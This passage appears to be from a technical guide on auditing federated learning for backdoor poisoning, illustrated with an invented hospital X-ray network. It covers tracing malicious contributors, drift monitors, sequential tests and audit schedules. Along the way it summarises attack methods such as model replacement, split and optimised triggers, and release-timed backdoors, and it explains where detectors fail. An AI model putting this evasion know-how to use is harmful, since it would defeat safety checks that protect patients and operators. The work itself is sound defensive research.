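A backdoor should follow a different curve. The trigger's effect should stay small at low weights, rise steeply and then level off, while predictions on ordinary X-rays hardly change. Nobody else's data contain the trigger, so nothing contradicts the attacker's label, and an ideal model would learn it at any weight above zero. Real models, however, need a minimum amount of poisoned training. In Zhao, Hu and Liu's experiments on poisoned instruction data, the backdoor hardly worked when one participant in ten was affected but usually worked when four were.

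A shortcut that the model learned without any attack, or a rare disease that only the newcomer treats, can produce the same curve, so the test is better at ruling out a change in the label mix than at proving an attack. Running it over more than one round also takes a lot of computation, because the operator has to repeat the training at each weight, preferably several times to see how much the results vary by chance.

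The auditor also needs to know how large a difference counts as suspicious. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) considers an authority that orders a model from a provider and wants to check it for a backdoor. The authority builds its own pool of models and uses them to set the threshold for judging the provider's. This usually worked even when the authority and the provider planted backdoors in different ways, but it did poorly in a few combinations. A federation could build a similar pool from small trial merges, some with harmless test backdoors, but the study didn't test that.

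### Ask others who hold similar data

A model can learn a true association that only the newcomer's data reveal. To check whether the association is true, the auditor asks other hospitals a question about it that they can answer from their records, such as how many of their patients with this marker had pneumonia. The auditor shouldn't tell them which answer to expect, and should also ask hospitals outside the federation if possible.

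Checking a strong association doesn't require many patients. Suppose 95 percent of patients with the marker have pneumonia in the new data, while the usual rate is 25 percent. If the true rate were 25 percent, the chance of finding eight or more pneumonia cases among ten patients with the marker would be about 1 in 2,400. If the true rate were 95 percent, the chance would be nearly 99 percent.

Asking hospitals what a marker on their X-rays means differs from having validators vote on the model's errors, as in BaFFLe. Zhang and colleagues found that BaFFLe often leaves artificial triggers working. A validator without any marked X-rays can't see the errors that the marker causes, but a hospital that uses the marker can explain what it means.

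Agreement from other hospitals is weaker evidence if those hospitals aren't independent. Two of them may have downloaded the same poisoned dataset or belong to the same owner. Disagreement can also mislead, because the marker may be meaningful only at the hospital that uses it. For the rarest conditions, there may be no other hospital to compare with.

### Trace the behaviour to its contributors

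Once the auditor has an input that the model gets wrong in a suspicious way, the operator can try to find out whose updates caused the error. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for this called FLForensics. During training, the server saves the global model and every participant's update at regular intervals, by default every ten rounds.

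FLForensics then calculates how far each participant pushed the model towards the wrong answer. For participant i, the score is

sᵢ = −Σ αₜ ∇ℓ(x, y; wₜ) · gᵢₜ

where x is the suspicious X-ray and y is the wrong label, here "pneumonia". The loss ℓ is small when the model wₜ gives x that label, and its gradient ∇ℓ points in the direction that increases the loss fastest. gᵢₜ is the participant's update in saved round t, rescaled to length 1, and αₜ is the learning rate. The score is positive if the participant's updates made the wrong answer more likely.

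An honest hospital with many pneumonia cases can also have a high score, because its updates make the model more likely to label any picture "pneumonia". FLForensics therefore calculates a second score, sᵢ′, in the same way but with a picture of random noise in place of x. The honest hospital should score high on both pictures, while an attacker should score high mainly on the one with the trigger.

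The method groups participants with similar pairs of scores and sets aside the groups whose average sᵢ is zero or negative. For each remaining group, it divides the average sᵢ′ by the average sᵢ. It accuses a group if this ratio is no higher than the ratio for all the remaining groups together. For example, suppose that 20 attackers have average scores of 8 and 1, and 10 honest participants with many pneumonia cases have averages of 6 and 6. The overall ratio is

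(20 × 1 + 10 × 6) / (20 × 8 + 10 × 6) ≈ 0.36.

The attackers' ratio is 0.125, so FLForensics accuses them. The honest group's ratio is 1, so it goes free.

Jia and colleagues tested the method on four image datasets and one dataset of tweets, using three kinds of attack, with a fifth of the participants malicious. It classified every participant correctly in 11 of the 15 combinations. In the other four, it missed at most 12.5 percent of the attackers and wrongly flagged at most 3.8 percent of honest participants. Without the second score, which provides the comparison with random noise, it wrongly flagged 10 to 16 percent of honest participants in 13 combinations.

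These results depend on starting with an input that activates a backdoor. The overall ratio is a weighted average of the groups' ratios, so at least one group's ratio is always at or below it. If any group has a positive score, FLForensics will therefore flag someone as an attacker even when nobody has attacked the model. In one test, the trigger was so small that the backdoor worked only 0.1 percent of the time. The method missed all 20 attackers and flagged 10 of the 80 honest participants.

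One proposed check is whether every remaining group has similar scores on the suspicious input and on the noise. If so, the error probably isn't the result of a backdoor. The check was right for 48 of 50 backdoor inputs and 49 of 50 ordinary mistakes. But tracing can only show which participant taught the model a behaviour, not why, so the check wouldn't necessarily protect an honest hospital whose marker had become a shortcut. That hospital did teach the model to link the marker with pneumonia.

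Weak attacks are harder to trace. When attackers poisoned each round with a probability of only 20 percent, the backdoor worked on 20 percent of trigger inputs and FLForensics missed 35 percent of the attackers. The experiments that varied the share of attackers never went below 10 percent. The clustering in FLForensics also looked for groups of at least seven participants, so the method would need to be adapted for a consortium of ten hospitals with one attacker.

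The operator also has to store every participant's updates, which ordinary secure aggregation prevents. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, 150 saved rounds with 100 participants took about 15 GB for a small model. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the archive adds a privacy risk if someone breaks into the server after training.

With secure aggregation, an operator can still run the suspicious input through the saved global models, find the rounds in which the wrong answer became more likely, and check who took part. *Never Too Late* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues) used attendance this way, but also examined individual updates. It identified attack rounds with about 80 percent accuracy, but attackers with only about 50 percent. If the server picks 10 of 100 participants at random each round, on average about one honest participant will attend any two given rounds by chance, and about 0.1 will attend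 any three. Attendance can therefore narrow down the suspects, but a few misidentified rounds can lead the operator to the wrong participant.

### Automatic monitors for drift and attacks

Most published monitor designs treat natural changes (drift) and attacks alike, although separating them automatically would save work. *Privacy Preserving Machine Learning Workflow* (2026) uses one measure of "client drift" for deliberate poisoning, labelling errors and ordinary changes in a participant's data. The operator can use such a measure to decide which participant to look at, but not to find out why that participant differs.

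Alhelou, Singh and Wang, in *Adaptive Federated Learning Defense Against Byzantine Attacks and Concept Drift in IIoT*, tried separate checks while developing a system that detects network intrusions. To look for drift, they compared each participant's data with reference data, using the population stability index:

PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of the two datasets that fall into range i. Participants that scored above 0.2 received less weight and extra local training. After a sudden drift, these changes raised the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.689 to 0.819.

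The version that Alhelou and colleagues installed on five small computers dropped the drift check and looked only for participants with unusually large weights. When it found any, the server switched to a merging rule that selects an update close to its neighbours. It kept an F1 score of 0.828 with two malicious participants. The researchers see the rule's removal of outliers of any origin as an advantage, but it is a drawback for an operator who wants to learn from unusual hospitals. Even the earlier version would have penalised the new hospitals in the pneumonia example. Their label mix gives an index well above 0.2, and the formula for reducing weights would cut their influence by about a third.

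*FedDAA* (2025) separates changes in the relationship between inputs and labels from changes in the inputs or the label mix alone, because earlier methods often confused them and threw away old data that were still useful. This could help an auditor rule out a change in the label mix. But this distinction alone can't separate a hospital with a different diagnostic rule from an attacker with a trigger, since both change the relationship between inputs and labels.

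*Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) proposes a drift detector for data streams that limits the influence of poisoned examples while still responding to real changes. The detector needs access to the examples, which a federated server never sees, but participants could run something similar locally.

### Combine the results

Even a good test gives mostly false alarms when backdoors are rare. Suppose 1 percent of merges contain a backdoor, and a test catches all of them but also flags 5 percent of harmless merges. Out of 10,000 merges, it will correctly flag 100 and wrongly flag 495, so about 17 percent of its alarms are right.

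Suppose a second test catches 80 percent of backdoors and flags 10 percent of harmless merges. It will flag 80 of the 100 real cases and about 50 of the 495 false ones, so a merge that both tests flag has about a 62 percent chance of containing a backdoor. A merge that only the first test flags has about a 4 percent chance, and these merges include the 20 backdoors that the second test missed.

This calculation assumes that the two tests' errors are independent, which is unlikely because the same unusual hospital can cause false alarms in both. If the second test flags half of the harmless merges that the first one flagged, two alarms raise the probability to only 24 percent. The auditor should therefore combine tests that use different evidence, such as inserting the marker and asking other hospitals about it. A second search for small patches may add little to the first.

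The probability needed for action depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Delaying a release for a few days may be reasonable at a probability of 17 percent. At 62 percent, more than a third of the accused would be innocent, so the operator shouldn't expel anyone on that evidence alone.

### What a wrong accusation costs

*Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) notes that when a system mistakes an honest participant for an attacker, the participant can lose its reputation, payments for taking part, and opportunities to work with others. Participants may also lose trust in the federation and leave.

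Excluding a hospital from the network can harm patients with rare conditions more than it harms the hospital. If one hospital holds 30 of the network's 40 cases of a rare lung disease, excluding it leaves only 10 for training, yet the model's overall accuracy may barely change.

The errors also tend to fall on the same few participants, as in the FedMAST experiments described earlier. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that a separate threshold for each participant might help, but a newcomer has no history to base one on.

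Better filters can reduce the problem. *FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) re-examines suspected participants before rejecting them and reports false alarm rates below 10 percent, compared with 31 to 32 percent for the closest defence of similar effectiveness. It replaces a rejected update with a scaled-down one from a similar participant. This protects the variety of the training data in general, but it can't replace cases that only the rejected hospital has.

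An operator can limit the harm by leaving out one suspicious update instead of excluding the participant from future rounds. The participant should see the evidence and have a chance to explain it, and the operator should keep suspicions confidential until someone has checked them.

### Choose a verdict

If the metal marker makes the model diagnose pneumonia in healthy lungs, patients may receive unnecessary treatment whether an attacker or an honest hospital caused the problem. The TrojAI report warns that attackers can exploit natural weaknesses in the same way as planted ones. The operator should therefore fix the shortcut without waiting to establish intent, which may be impossible. For example, the hospitals could crop the marker out of their X-rays or add training X-rays of healthy patients with the marker, and then repeat the audit.

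Removing a backdoor from a finished model is less reliable than going back to a version from before it appeared. In *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) subtract the attacker's past updates and use another model's outputs to restore the lost performance. They report removing the planted backdoors completely, but the TrojAI report describes complete removal as an unsolved problem because some weaknesses may remain unnoticed. Retraining without the suspected attackers is safer if tracing has found them all. In one test by Jia and colleagues, tracing had missed 10 percent of the attackers, but retraining still lowered the backdoor's success rate from 17.4 to 5.6 percent and slightly raised ordinary accuracy.

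| Verdict | Typical evidence | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Expected shift | The changes fit the verified label mix or a confirmed medical difference, and no inserted feature controls the answer | Accept the model, save it as the new reference, and adjust thresholds if the newcomers made some patients' results worse |
| Harmful accident | A feature causes wrong answers, and records or equipment settings give an innocent explanation | Restore the old version, correct the data, retrain and audit again; keep the hospital in the network |
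| Probable backdoor | A feature sends unrelated inputs to one label, the effect needs the newcomers' updates, and nobody finds an innocent explanation | Restore a version from before the effect appeared, suspend the suspects, preserve the evidence and investigate outside the model before expelling anyone |
| Undecided | The tests disagree, or the auditor lacks the data to run them | Keep using the old version, hold back the disputed updates, say which evidence is missing and set a date for a decision |

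## How often to audit

An audit's result applies only to the version tested, and the next round of training replaces that version. Most operators lack the resources to test every version thoroughly. How long they can wait between audits depends on how fast a participant can plant a backdoor, how long the backdoor lasts, when users receive the model, and the resources needed to run the tests and handle false alarms.

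The release date matters because a backdoor can do harm only once people use the version that contains it. A hospital network that releases its model twice a year can find a backdoor 30 rounds late without endangering patients, as long as it finds it before the release. If phones receive a new model after every round, each round of delay exposes their owners to the backdoor.

### How fast a backdoor appears

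Model replacement can plant a backdoor in one round. In BackFed, Dao and colleagues made a tenth of the participants malicious and had them all use model replacement in the same round. With plain averaging, the backdoor worked on 99.4 percent of trigger inputs on CIFAR-10 and 87.6 percent on handwritten characters. When the server limited the size of updates, neither rate exceeded 0.5 percent.

Poisoning the training data without scaling up the model updates takes longer, but a limit on update size does little to stop it. In another BackFed test, malicious participants poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures for 300 rounds, taking part whenever the server happened to pick them. Over the last 30 rounds, a fixed trigger pattern worked 58 percent of the time with plain averaging and 49 percent with the limit.

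How quickly a backdoor takes hold also depends on how often the attackers take part. In the split-trigger experiments by Lian and colleagues, four attackers who used the whole trigger and joined all 20 rounds brought a CIFAR-10 backdoor to a 92 percent success rate. With about the same number of malicious updates spread over 200 rounds, it reached 87 percent. The sketch-recognition backdoor took 38 rounds to reach 50 percent, so an audit right after a newcomer joins may come too early, and the operator needs a second one a few dozen rounds later.

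### How long a backdoor lasts

After the 300 attack rounds, Dao and colleagues trained for another 300 rounds with honest participants only. They define a backdoor's lifespan as the number of those later rounds in which its success rate stays above 50 percent. The table gives the results with plain averaging.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10: highest success rate | CIFAR-10: lifespan in rounds | FEMNIST: highest success rate | FEMNIST: lifespan in rounds |
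|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern | 70.5% | 263 | 67.9% | 48 |
| Pattern split among attackers | 46.1% | 0 | 0.3% | 0 |
| Rare natural inputs | 50.5% | 0 | 94.0% | 198 |
| Optimised pattern (A3FL) | 98.2% | 299 | 61.6% | 40 |
| Pattern from a trained generator (IBA) | 100% | 299 | 98.1% | 299 |

A lifespan of 299 means the backdoor still worked when the experiment ended. On CIFAR-10, part of this persistence may come from the clean model, because optimised triggers worked on up to 60 percent of pictures before any poisoning. Training by honest participants may never remove such a weakness.

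A backdoor with a lifespan of zero can still do harm. The one tied to rare inputs on CIFAR-10 had an average success rate of 47 percent at the end of the attack, just below the 50 percent cut-off. In *STAIN-FL*, Kaur, Mohan and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in a model that looks for assaults, robberies and accidents in surveillance video. The trigger was low light, which made the model label dim scenes as normal. With plain averaging, the success rate stayed above 25 percent for an average of 336 rounds after the attack, but above 50 percent for only a few. By BackFed's definition this backdoor had a very short lifespan, although the model still overlooked more than a quarter of the incidents in dim scenes. The operator should choose the cut-off according to how much harm a partly working backdoor could do.

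A strong backdoor can fade quickly. When the BackFed server took the median of the updates instead of the average, the fixed pattern on CIFAR-10 peaked at 91 percent but lasted only 6 rounds. A low server learning rate slows both the planting and the fading of a backdoor. Dao and colleagues recommend a rate of 0.4 to 0.6 as a compromise, where 1 means the server adopts the average update in full.

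Backdoors lasted especially long in the two text models tested, a word predictor and a tweet sentiment classifier. After 200 rounds of model replacement, both backdoors still worked more than 95 percent of the time through 200 clean rounds. Over the last 50 clean rounds, the success rate of the word predictor's backdoor fell by less than 1 percent.

Lian and colleagues collected persistence figures from 19 studies of coordinated attacks. After 120 clean rounds, one attack still worked on 99.5 percent of trigger inputs for handwritten digits, 79.5 percent for CIFAR-10 and 57.8 percent for traffic signs. After 100 rounds, a second attack kept a success rate of more than 60 percent and a third kept 86.7 percent, though the third attack's figure is the best of three runs. Twelve of the 19 studies reported no clean period, so their success rates measure how well a backdoor works during an attack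 but not how long it survives afterwards.

In one set of CIFAR-10 runs, 100 clean rounds reduced the success rate of a backdoor planted over 200 rounds from 87 to 53 percent, and that of a backdoor planted over 20 rounds from 92 to 32 percent. In a simple network for recognizing digits, the backdoor's success rate fell only from 99.3 to 97.5 percent. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) reports a backdoor that stayed effective for more than 1,000 rounds, although the attackers took part only in the first 400.

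These differences are too large for a general rule about how long a backdoor lasts. An operator who needs an estimate could plant a harmless test backdoor in a small trial federation and measure how quickly it fades. Long persistence does help the auditor in one way, because a backdoor that survives for 200 rounds will still be there at the next audit.

### A model of planting and fading

In *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026) calculate how the planting and fading of backdoors balance out. In their set-up, the model's owner gives each training step to a random outside trainer, who is malicious with probability p. An attacker needs τ malicious steps to plant a backdoor, which then survives up to π honest steps in a row.

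They describe this as a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its current state and on chance. The states I₀ to I_{τ−1} count malicious steps before the backdoor works. Once it works, the states A₀ to A_π count the honest steps since the last malicious one. After π + 1 honest steps in a row, the backdoor stops working, and the chain returns to I_{τ−1}, one malicious step short of a working backdoor.

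The expected time to plant the backdoor depends on what honest steps do to an unfinished one:

- If they leave the attacker's progress intact, planting takes τ/p steps.
- If each honest step erases all progress, it takes (1 − p^τ) / ((1 − p) p^τ) steps.

With p = 0.1 and τ = 5, the first formula gives 50 steps. The second gives about 111,000, because in that case the attacker needs five turns in a row. Real training probably lies between the two, so an operator can't count on the larger figure.

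If π = 10, a planted backdoor works for about 22 steps before it fades. If the attacker's progress survives the honest steps, a single malicious step then revives the backdoor, and the wait for that step is 10 steps on average. The backdoor therefore works about 22/(22 + 10) ≈ 69 percent of the time. If each honest step erases all progress, it works only 0.02 percent of the time.

The owner can also check steps by repeating them. If the owner checks a random 10 percent of steps and every check is reliable, five malicious steps all go undetected with probability 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, and fifty with probability 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005. Seddik and colleagues assume that a check catches 90 percent of malicious steps, which raises these probabilities to 0.62 and 0.009. Occasional checks will therefore probably miss an attack that takes only a few steps but detect one that continues for many. A trainer who fails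 a check also loses a fifth of its weight in the draw, so it gets fewer turns later.

In a simulation on CIFAR-10 with 100 trainers, half of them malicious, the backdoor worked on 99.5 percent of trigger inputs without checks and 7.2 percent with them. The checks added less than 3 percent to the running time and didn't lower accuracy on ordinary inputs.

This result is weaker for federated learning, for two reasons. First, many participants contribute to each round, so a single round can mix malicious and honest contributions. If 10 of 100 participants are malicious and the server picks 10 at random, about two thirds of rounds will include at least one attacker, nearly always alongside honest participants. Second, the server can't repeat a hospital's training step, because it doesn't have the hospital's data. It can audit the merged model at random times instead, but with a lower and mostly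 unknown chance of detection.

The model also depends on the attacker not knowing the release date, because a backdoor planted just before release has no time to fade. Members of a hospital network usually know the date, so the operator should always audit the exact version it is about to release.

### What false alarms cost

Dao and colleagues also ran six screening methods on FEMNIST in rounds without an attacker, with 30 participants per round. The table shows how many honest updates each method flagged, and how many malicious ones it caught in separate tests with a fixed pattern. The model's accuracy without screening was 74.8 percent.

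| Method | Honest updates flagged | Average flags per round | Malicious updates caught | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 39.3% | 11.8 | 69% | 72.6% |
| DeepSight | 25.6% | 7.7 | 94% | 73.7% |
| RFLBAT | 7.7% | 2.3 | 24% | 70.7% |
| Multi-Krum | 0% | 0 | 26% | 72.5% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 99.1% | 29.7 | 43% | 61.3% |
| FLDetector | 5% | 1.5 | 21% | 74.1% |

Multi-Krum removed no updates in clean rounds, but this is weak evidence of its quality because the benchmark gives the server the number of malicious updates in each round. BackdoorIndicator flagged almost every participant in clean rounds, but caught fewer than half of the malicious updates in the attack tests. DeepSight caught most of them, but an operator who followed up on every flag would investigate nearly eight honest participants each round.

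These methods judge single updates, so their rates don't apply to tests of the merged model. An operator can measure the rates for its planned tests by running them on earlier versions of the model that it trusts.

### Why repeating a test causes false alarms

A test with a 5 percent false alarm rate seems acceptable until the operator runs it every round. If the results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 rounds is

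1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4 percent.

Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, notes that any ordinary test will raise a false alarm if someone repeats it for long enough, even when the model never changes. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured this in a monitoring system that repeated a 5 percent test with every new result. It raised a false alarm on 75 percent of data streams in which nothing had changed.

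The operator could divide the 5 percent among the rounds, allowing 0.05 percent for each of 100 rounds. This requires knowing the number of rounds in advance, and it makes each test miss more real changes. Adding up evidence from round to round works better.

### Cumulative-sum charts

A cumulative-sum chart keeps a running total of small deviations. Let zₜ be the number of standard deviations by which the error rate in round t exceeds its usual level. The total is

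Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − c)

and the chart raises an alarm when Sₜ passes a threshold h. The allowance c pulls the total back towards zero when nothing has changed. According to Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, the best value of c is half the shift that the user wants to detect, so a chart tuned to a rise of one standard deviation uses 0.5.

Suppose c = 0.5 and h = 5, and z is 1.0, 1.6, 0.4, 2.0, 1.5 and 1.8 over six rounds. The total after each round is 0.5, 1.6, 1.5, 3.0, 4.0 and 5.3, so the chart raises an alarm in the sixth round, even though no single round was more than two standard deviations above normal.

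The software company SAS defines a chart's average run length as the expected number of samples before it signals. The run should be long when nothing has changed and short after a real change. Under a standard approximation for independent, normally distributed results, this chart raises a false alarm about once every 940 rounds and takes an average of 10 rounds to detect a rise of one standard deviation. A test that judged each round separately, with the same false alarm rate, would take about 50 rounds.

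Counting errors in both directions for ten classes requires 20 charts, which together would raise a false alarm about every 47 rounds. Increasing the alarm threshold h to 7 extends this to about 350 rounds, while the average detection time rises only from 10 rounds to 14.

*Adversarial Client Detection via Non-parametric Subspace Monitoring* (2023) applies such charts to federated learning. It keeps one chart for each participant's updates and flags the participant with the highest total as adversarial once that total passes the threshold. It assumes that all participants draw their data from the same distribution, and a hospital with unusual patients violates that assumption.

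When participants report the test results, a dishonest one can delay detection. *Byzantine Fault Tolerant Distributed Quickest Change Detection* (2013) shows that making false alarms ten times rarer adds a roughly fixed number of rounds to the delay if everyone is honest, but can make the delay about ten times longer if one reporter is compromised. The paper proposes that each reporter run its own chart and that the centre act only when a second reporter raises an alarm.

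Even large changes take time to detect. *Sharp Gaussian approximations for Decentralized Federated Learning* (2025) simulated ten participants, five of whom changed their behaviour at step 250 of 500. The paper's sequential test raised false alarms in 4.6 percent of runs without an attack. It detected the smallest change in 17 percent of runs. It detected a change twice as large in 97 percent of runs, about 160 steps after the change began. A change six times as large as the smallest still took about 85 steps to detect.

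### Tests that can stop at any time

A cumulative-sum chart makes false alarms rarer, but one will still come eventually. Another family of tests limits the chance of ever raising one. These tests use a score, E, that starts at 1 and has no tendency to grow if nothing has changed. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) gives the result behind them, Ville's inequality, which implies that

P(E ever reaches 20) ≤ 1/20.

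A gambler in a fair game is in the same position. Someone who starts with $1 and can't borrow has at most a 5 percent chance of ever holding $20, however long the game lasts.

Li uses such bets to find out whether an AI model that grades other models has changed. The grader repeatedly scores a fixed set of items that people have already labelled, so only a change in the grader can shift the results. An auditor could do the same with a merged model. Suppose the last accepted version misses 5 percent of a fixed set of 1,000 photographs. In each round, the auditor draws 20 of them at random, allowing repeats, and multiplies E by

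- 1 + 2 × 0.95 = 2.9 for each photograph the new model gets wrong;
- 1 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.9 for each one it gets right.

The 2 is the size of the bet. If the error rate is still 5 percent, the average factor is 0.05 × 2.9 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 1, so the bet is fair. If three rounds have 1, 4 and 3 errors, E becomes 0.39, then 5.1, then 20.9, and the auditor raises an alarm. The auditor can stop after any photograph or continue for 1,000 rounds, and the chance of a false alarm never exceeds 5 percent.

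With a fixed bet, E falls while nothing is wrong. Each round with one error in 20 photographs reduces E to about 0.4 of its value, so ten such rounds leave it near 0.0001, and E would then take a long time to reach 20 after an attack. Li avoids most of this decline by setting each bet from earlier results, which keeps the bets small when nothing suggests a change. An operator can also restart the test whenever newcomers join. Ten restarts would raise the chance of a false alarm to about 40 percent, but raising the threshold from 20 to 200 brings it back to 5 percent.

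Li's test detected a silent change of grader in all 60 runs. A Page–Hinkley detector, a close relative of the cumulative-sum chart, stayed within its false alarm limit but detected a real change in only 8 percent of runs. In Farran's experiments, another test of this type detected about as many changes as the best alternatives, but it took much longer to detect changes that affected only some of the inputs, as a backdoor's side effects would.

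The guarantee no longer holds if the model's normal behaviour breaks the test's assumptions. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) ran related detectors on real forecasting data, which raised alarms in all 135 runs at every threshold tried. A federated model's error rate also varies between honest rounds. If it often rises to 6 percent, the game above is no longer fair. The auditor could treat 7 percent as normal, then count how often the test raises an alarm on past rounds that proved harmless.

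The starting point also has to be trustworthy. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) uses such a test to detect the theft of a model's weights, and its guarantee covers only changes that follow a period when the server was known to be safe. In a federation, the test would likewise treat a backdoor in the last accepted version as normal behaviour. No way of adding up ordinary errors can reveal a trigger that leaves them unchanged.

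### How long detection takes

Suppose the auditor searches for triggers every k rounds, and each search finds an existing backdoor with probability d. The first search comes on average k/2 rounds after the backdoor appears. On average (1 − d)/d searches miss it before one succeeds, and each miss costs another k rounds:

expected delay = k/2 + k(1 − d)/d

A good search that has a 90% chance of finding a problem each time (d = 0.9), run every 20 rounds, takes 12.2 rounds on average to find it. A weak search with a 30% chance (d = 0.3), run every 5 rounds, takes 14.2. The operator may therefore gain more from improving the search than from running it more often.

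The formula is too optimistic because it assumes that each search has an independent chance of finding a given backdoor. Suppose four in five backdoors use small patches, and the search finds every patch but no other kind of trigger. With d = 0.8 and k = 10, the formula gives an average delay of 7.5 rounds, but the auditor finds the patches after an average of 5 rounds and never finds the rest. Searching twice as often would halve the delay for patches but still find no semantic triggers. The auditor should therefore vary the kind of test between audits, as well as the test inputs and the starting points of the search.

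### A possible schedule

The following schedule is for an invented network of 20 hospitals that trains for 300 rounds a year, admits four groups of newcomers and releases the model six times. The costs, also invented, are $20 for a cheap test and $2,000 for a deep audit, which includes a trigger search and a comparison with the reference models.

| Test | When | Times a year | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
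| Errors by class and by hospital, with running totals | Every round | 300 | $6,000 |
| Deep audit | Right after a group of newcomers joins | 4 | $8,000 |
| Deep audit | 40 rounds after the group joined | 4 | $8,000 |
| Deep audit | At random, with a 1 in 50 chance each round | About 6 | $12,000 |
| Deep audit | Before each release | 6 | $12,000 |

The schedule costs $46,000 a year in total, compared with $600,000 for a deep audit every round. False alarms widen the gap. If a deep audit has a 5 percent false alarm rate and each false alarm costs $5,000 to investigate, false alarms would add about $5,000 a year under the schedule and $75,000 with a deep audit every round.

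BaFFLe's votes could serve as the quick tests in the first row. The operator should draw the random audit rounds privately so that participants can't predict them. Fixed audits are still needed because, with a 1 in 50 chance of a random audit each round, a given stretch of 100 rounds has about a 13 percent chance of containing none.

Once the auditor approves a version for release, the operator shouldn't merge any more updates into it. A phone network that releases a new version every round can't follow this rule with deep audits, so it should release less often or keep new versions on a few test devices until an audit is done. Where participants come and go quickly, the operator can admit newcomers in batches. Weekly batches would have grouped Pluralis-8B's 669 arrivals over 40 days into about six batches.

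Official rules for medical software also link testing to changes. The US Food and Drug Administration lets manufacturers get planned changes to AI-based devices approved in advance. In a "predetermined change control plan", the manufacturer describes the changes, how it will test each one and the risks. The agency's December 2024 guidance doesn't set a fixed number of days or training rounds between tests. A hospital network could write a similar plan for merges, stating which tests a new version must pass before doctors use it.

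### Old versions and repairs

The operator can undo an attack only if it has kept a version of the model from before the attack began. In the invented network, it could keep the last 20 versions, every tenth one from the 180 rounds before that, the version from just before each group joined, and every release. After a year, that comes to about 48 versions, which would take up about 480 MB for a 10 MB model and 480 GB for a 10 GB one.

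If an attack began in round 100 and the auditor finds it in round 140, rolling the model back to before the attack loses 40 rounds of every hospital's work. The operator can't simply merge the honest updates from those rounds again, because the hospitals calculated them from a model that already contained the attacker's changes. Lian and colleagues list a defence called FedRecover that rebuilds a model from stored updates, but ordinary secure aggregation prevents the server from storing them. If the operator released a version of the model during those 40 rounds, it also has to withdraw that version.

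Repairing the current model avoids this loss but may reduce accuracy, as it did when Lian and colleagues retrained models with a reconstructed trigger. They also tried two simpler repairs on the same CIFAR-10 models, again with 100 clean pictures. Further training on the clean pictures reduced accuracy by roughly 5 percentage points and left the backdoors about as strong as before. Fine-pruning, which also removes parts of the network that clean pictures hardly use, had similar results. In one model, the backdoor's success rate rose from 81 to 83 percent. The researchers tried only one configuration of each method, and more clean data might improve the results.

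Unlearning means subtracting an attacker's past updates from the model, so the operator needs an archive of individual updates and a correct list of attackers. Late in training, when 40 rounds add little accuracy, restoring an earlier version probably takes less work than repairing the current one. The operator should give the restored version a deep audit before training resumes, since the attack may have begun before the earliest evidence of it.
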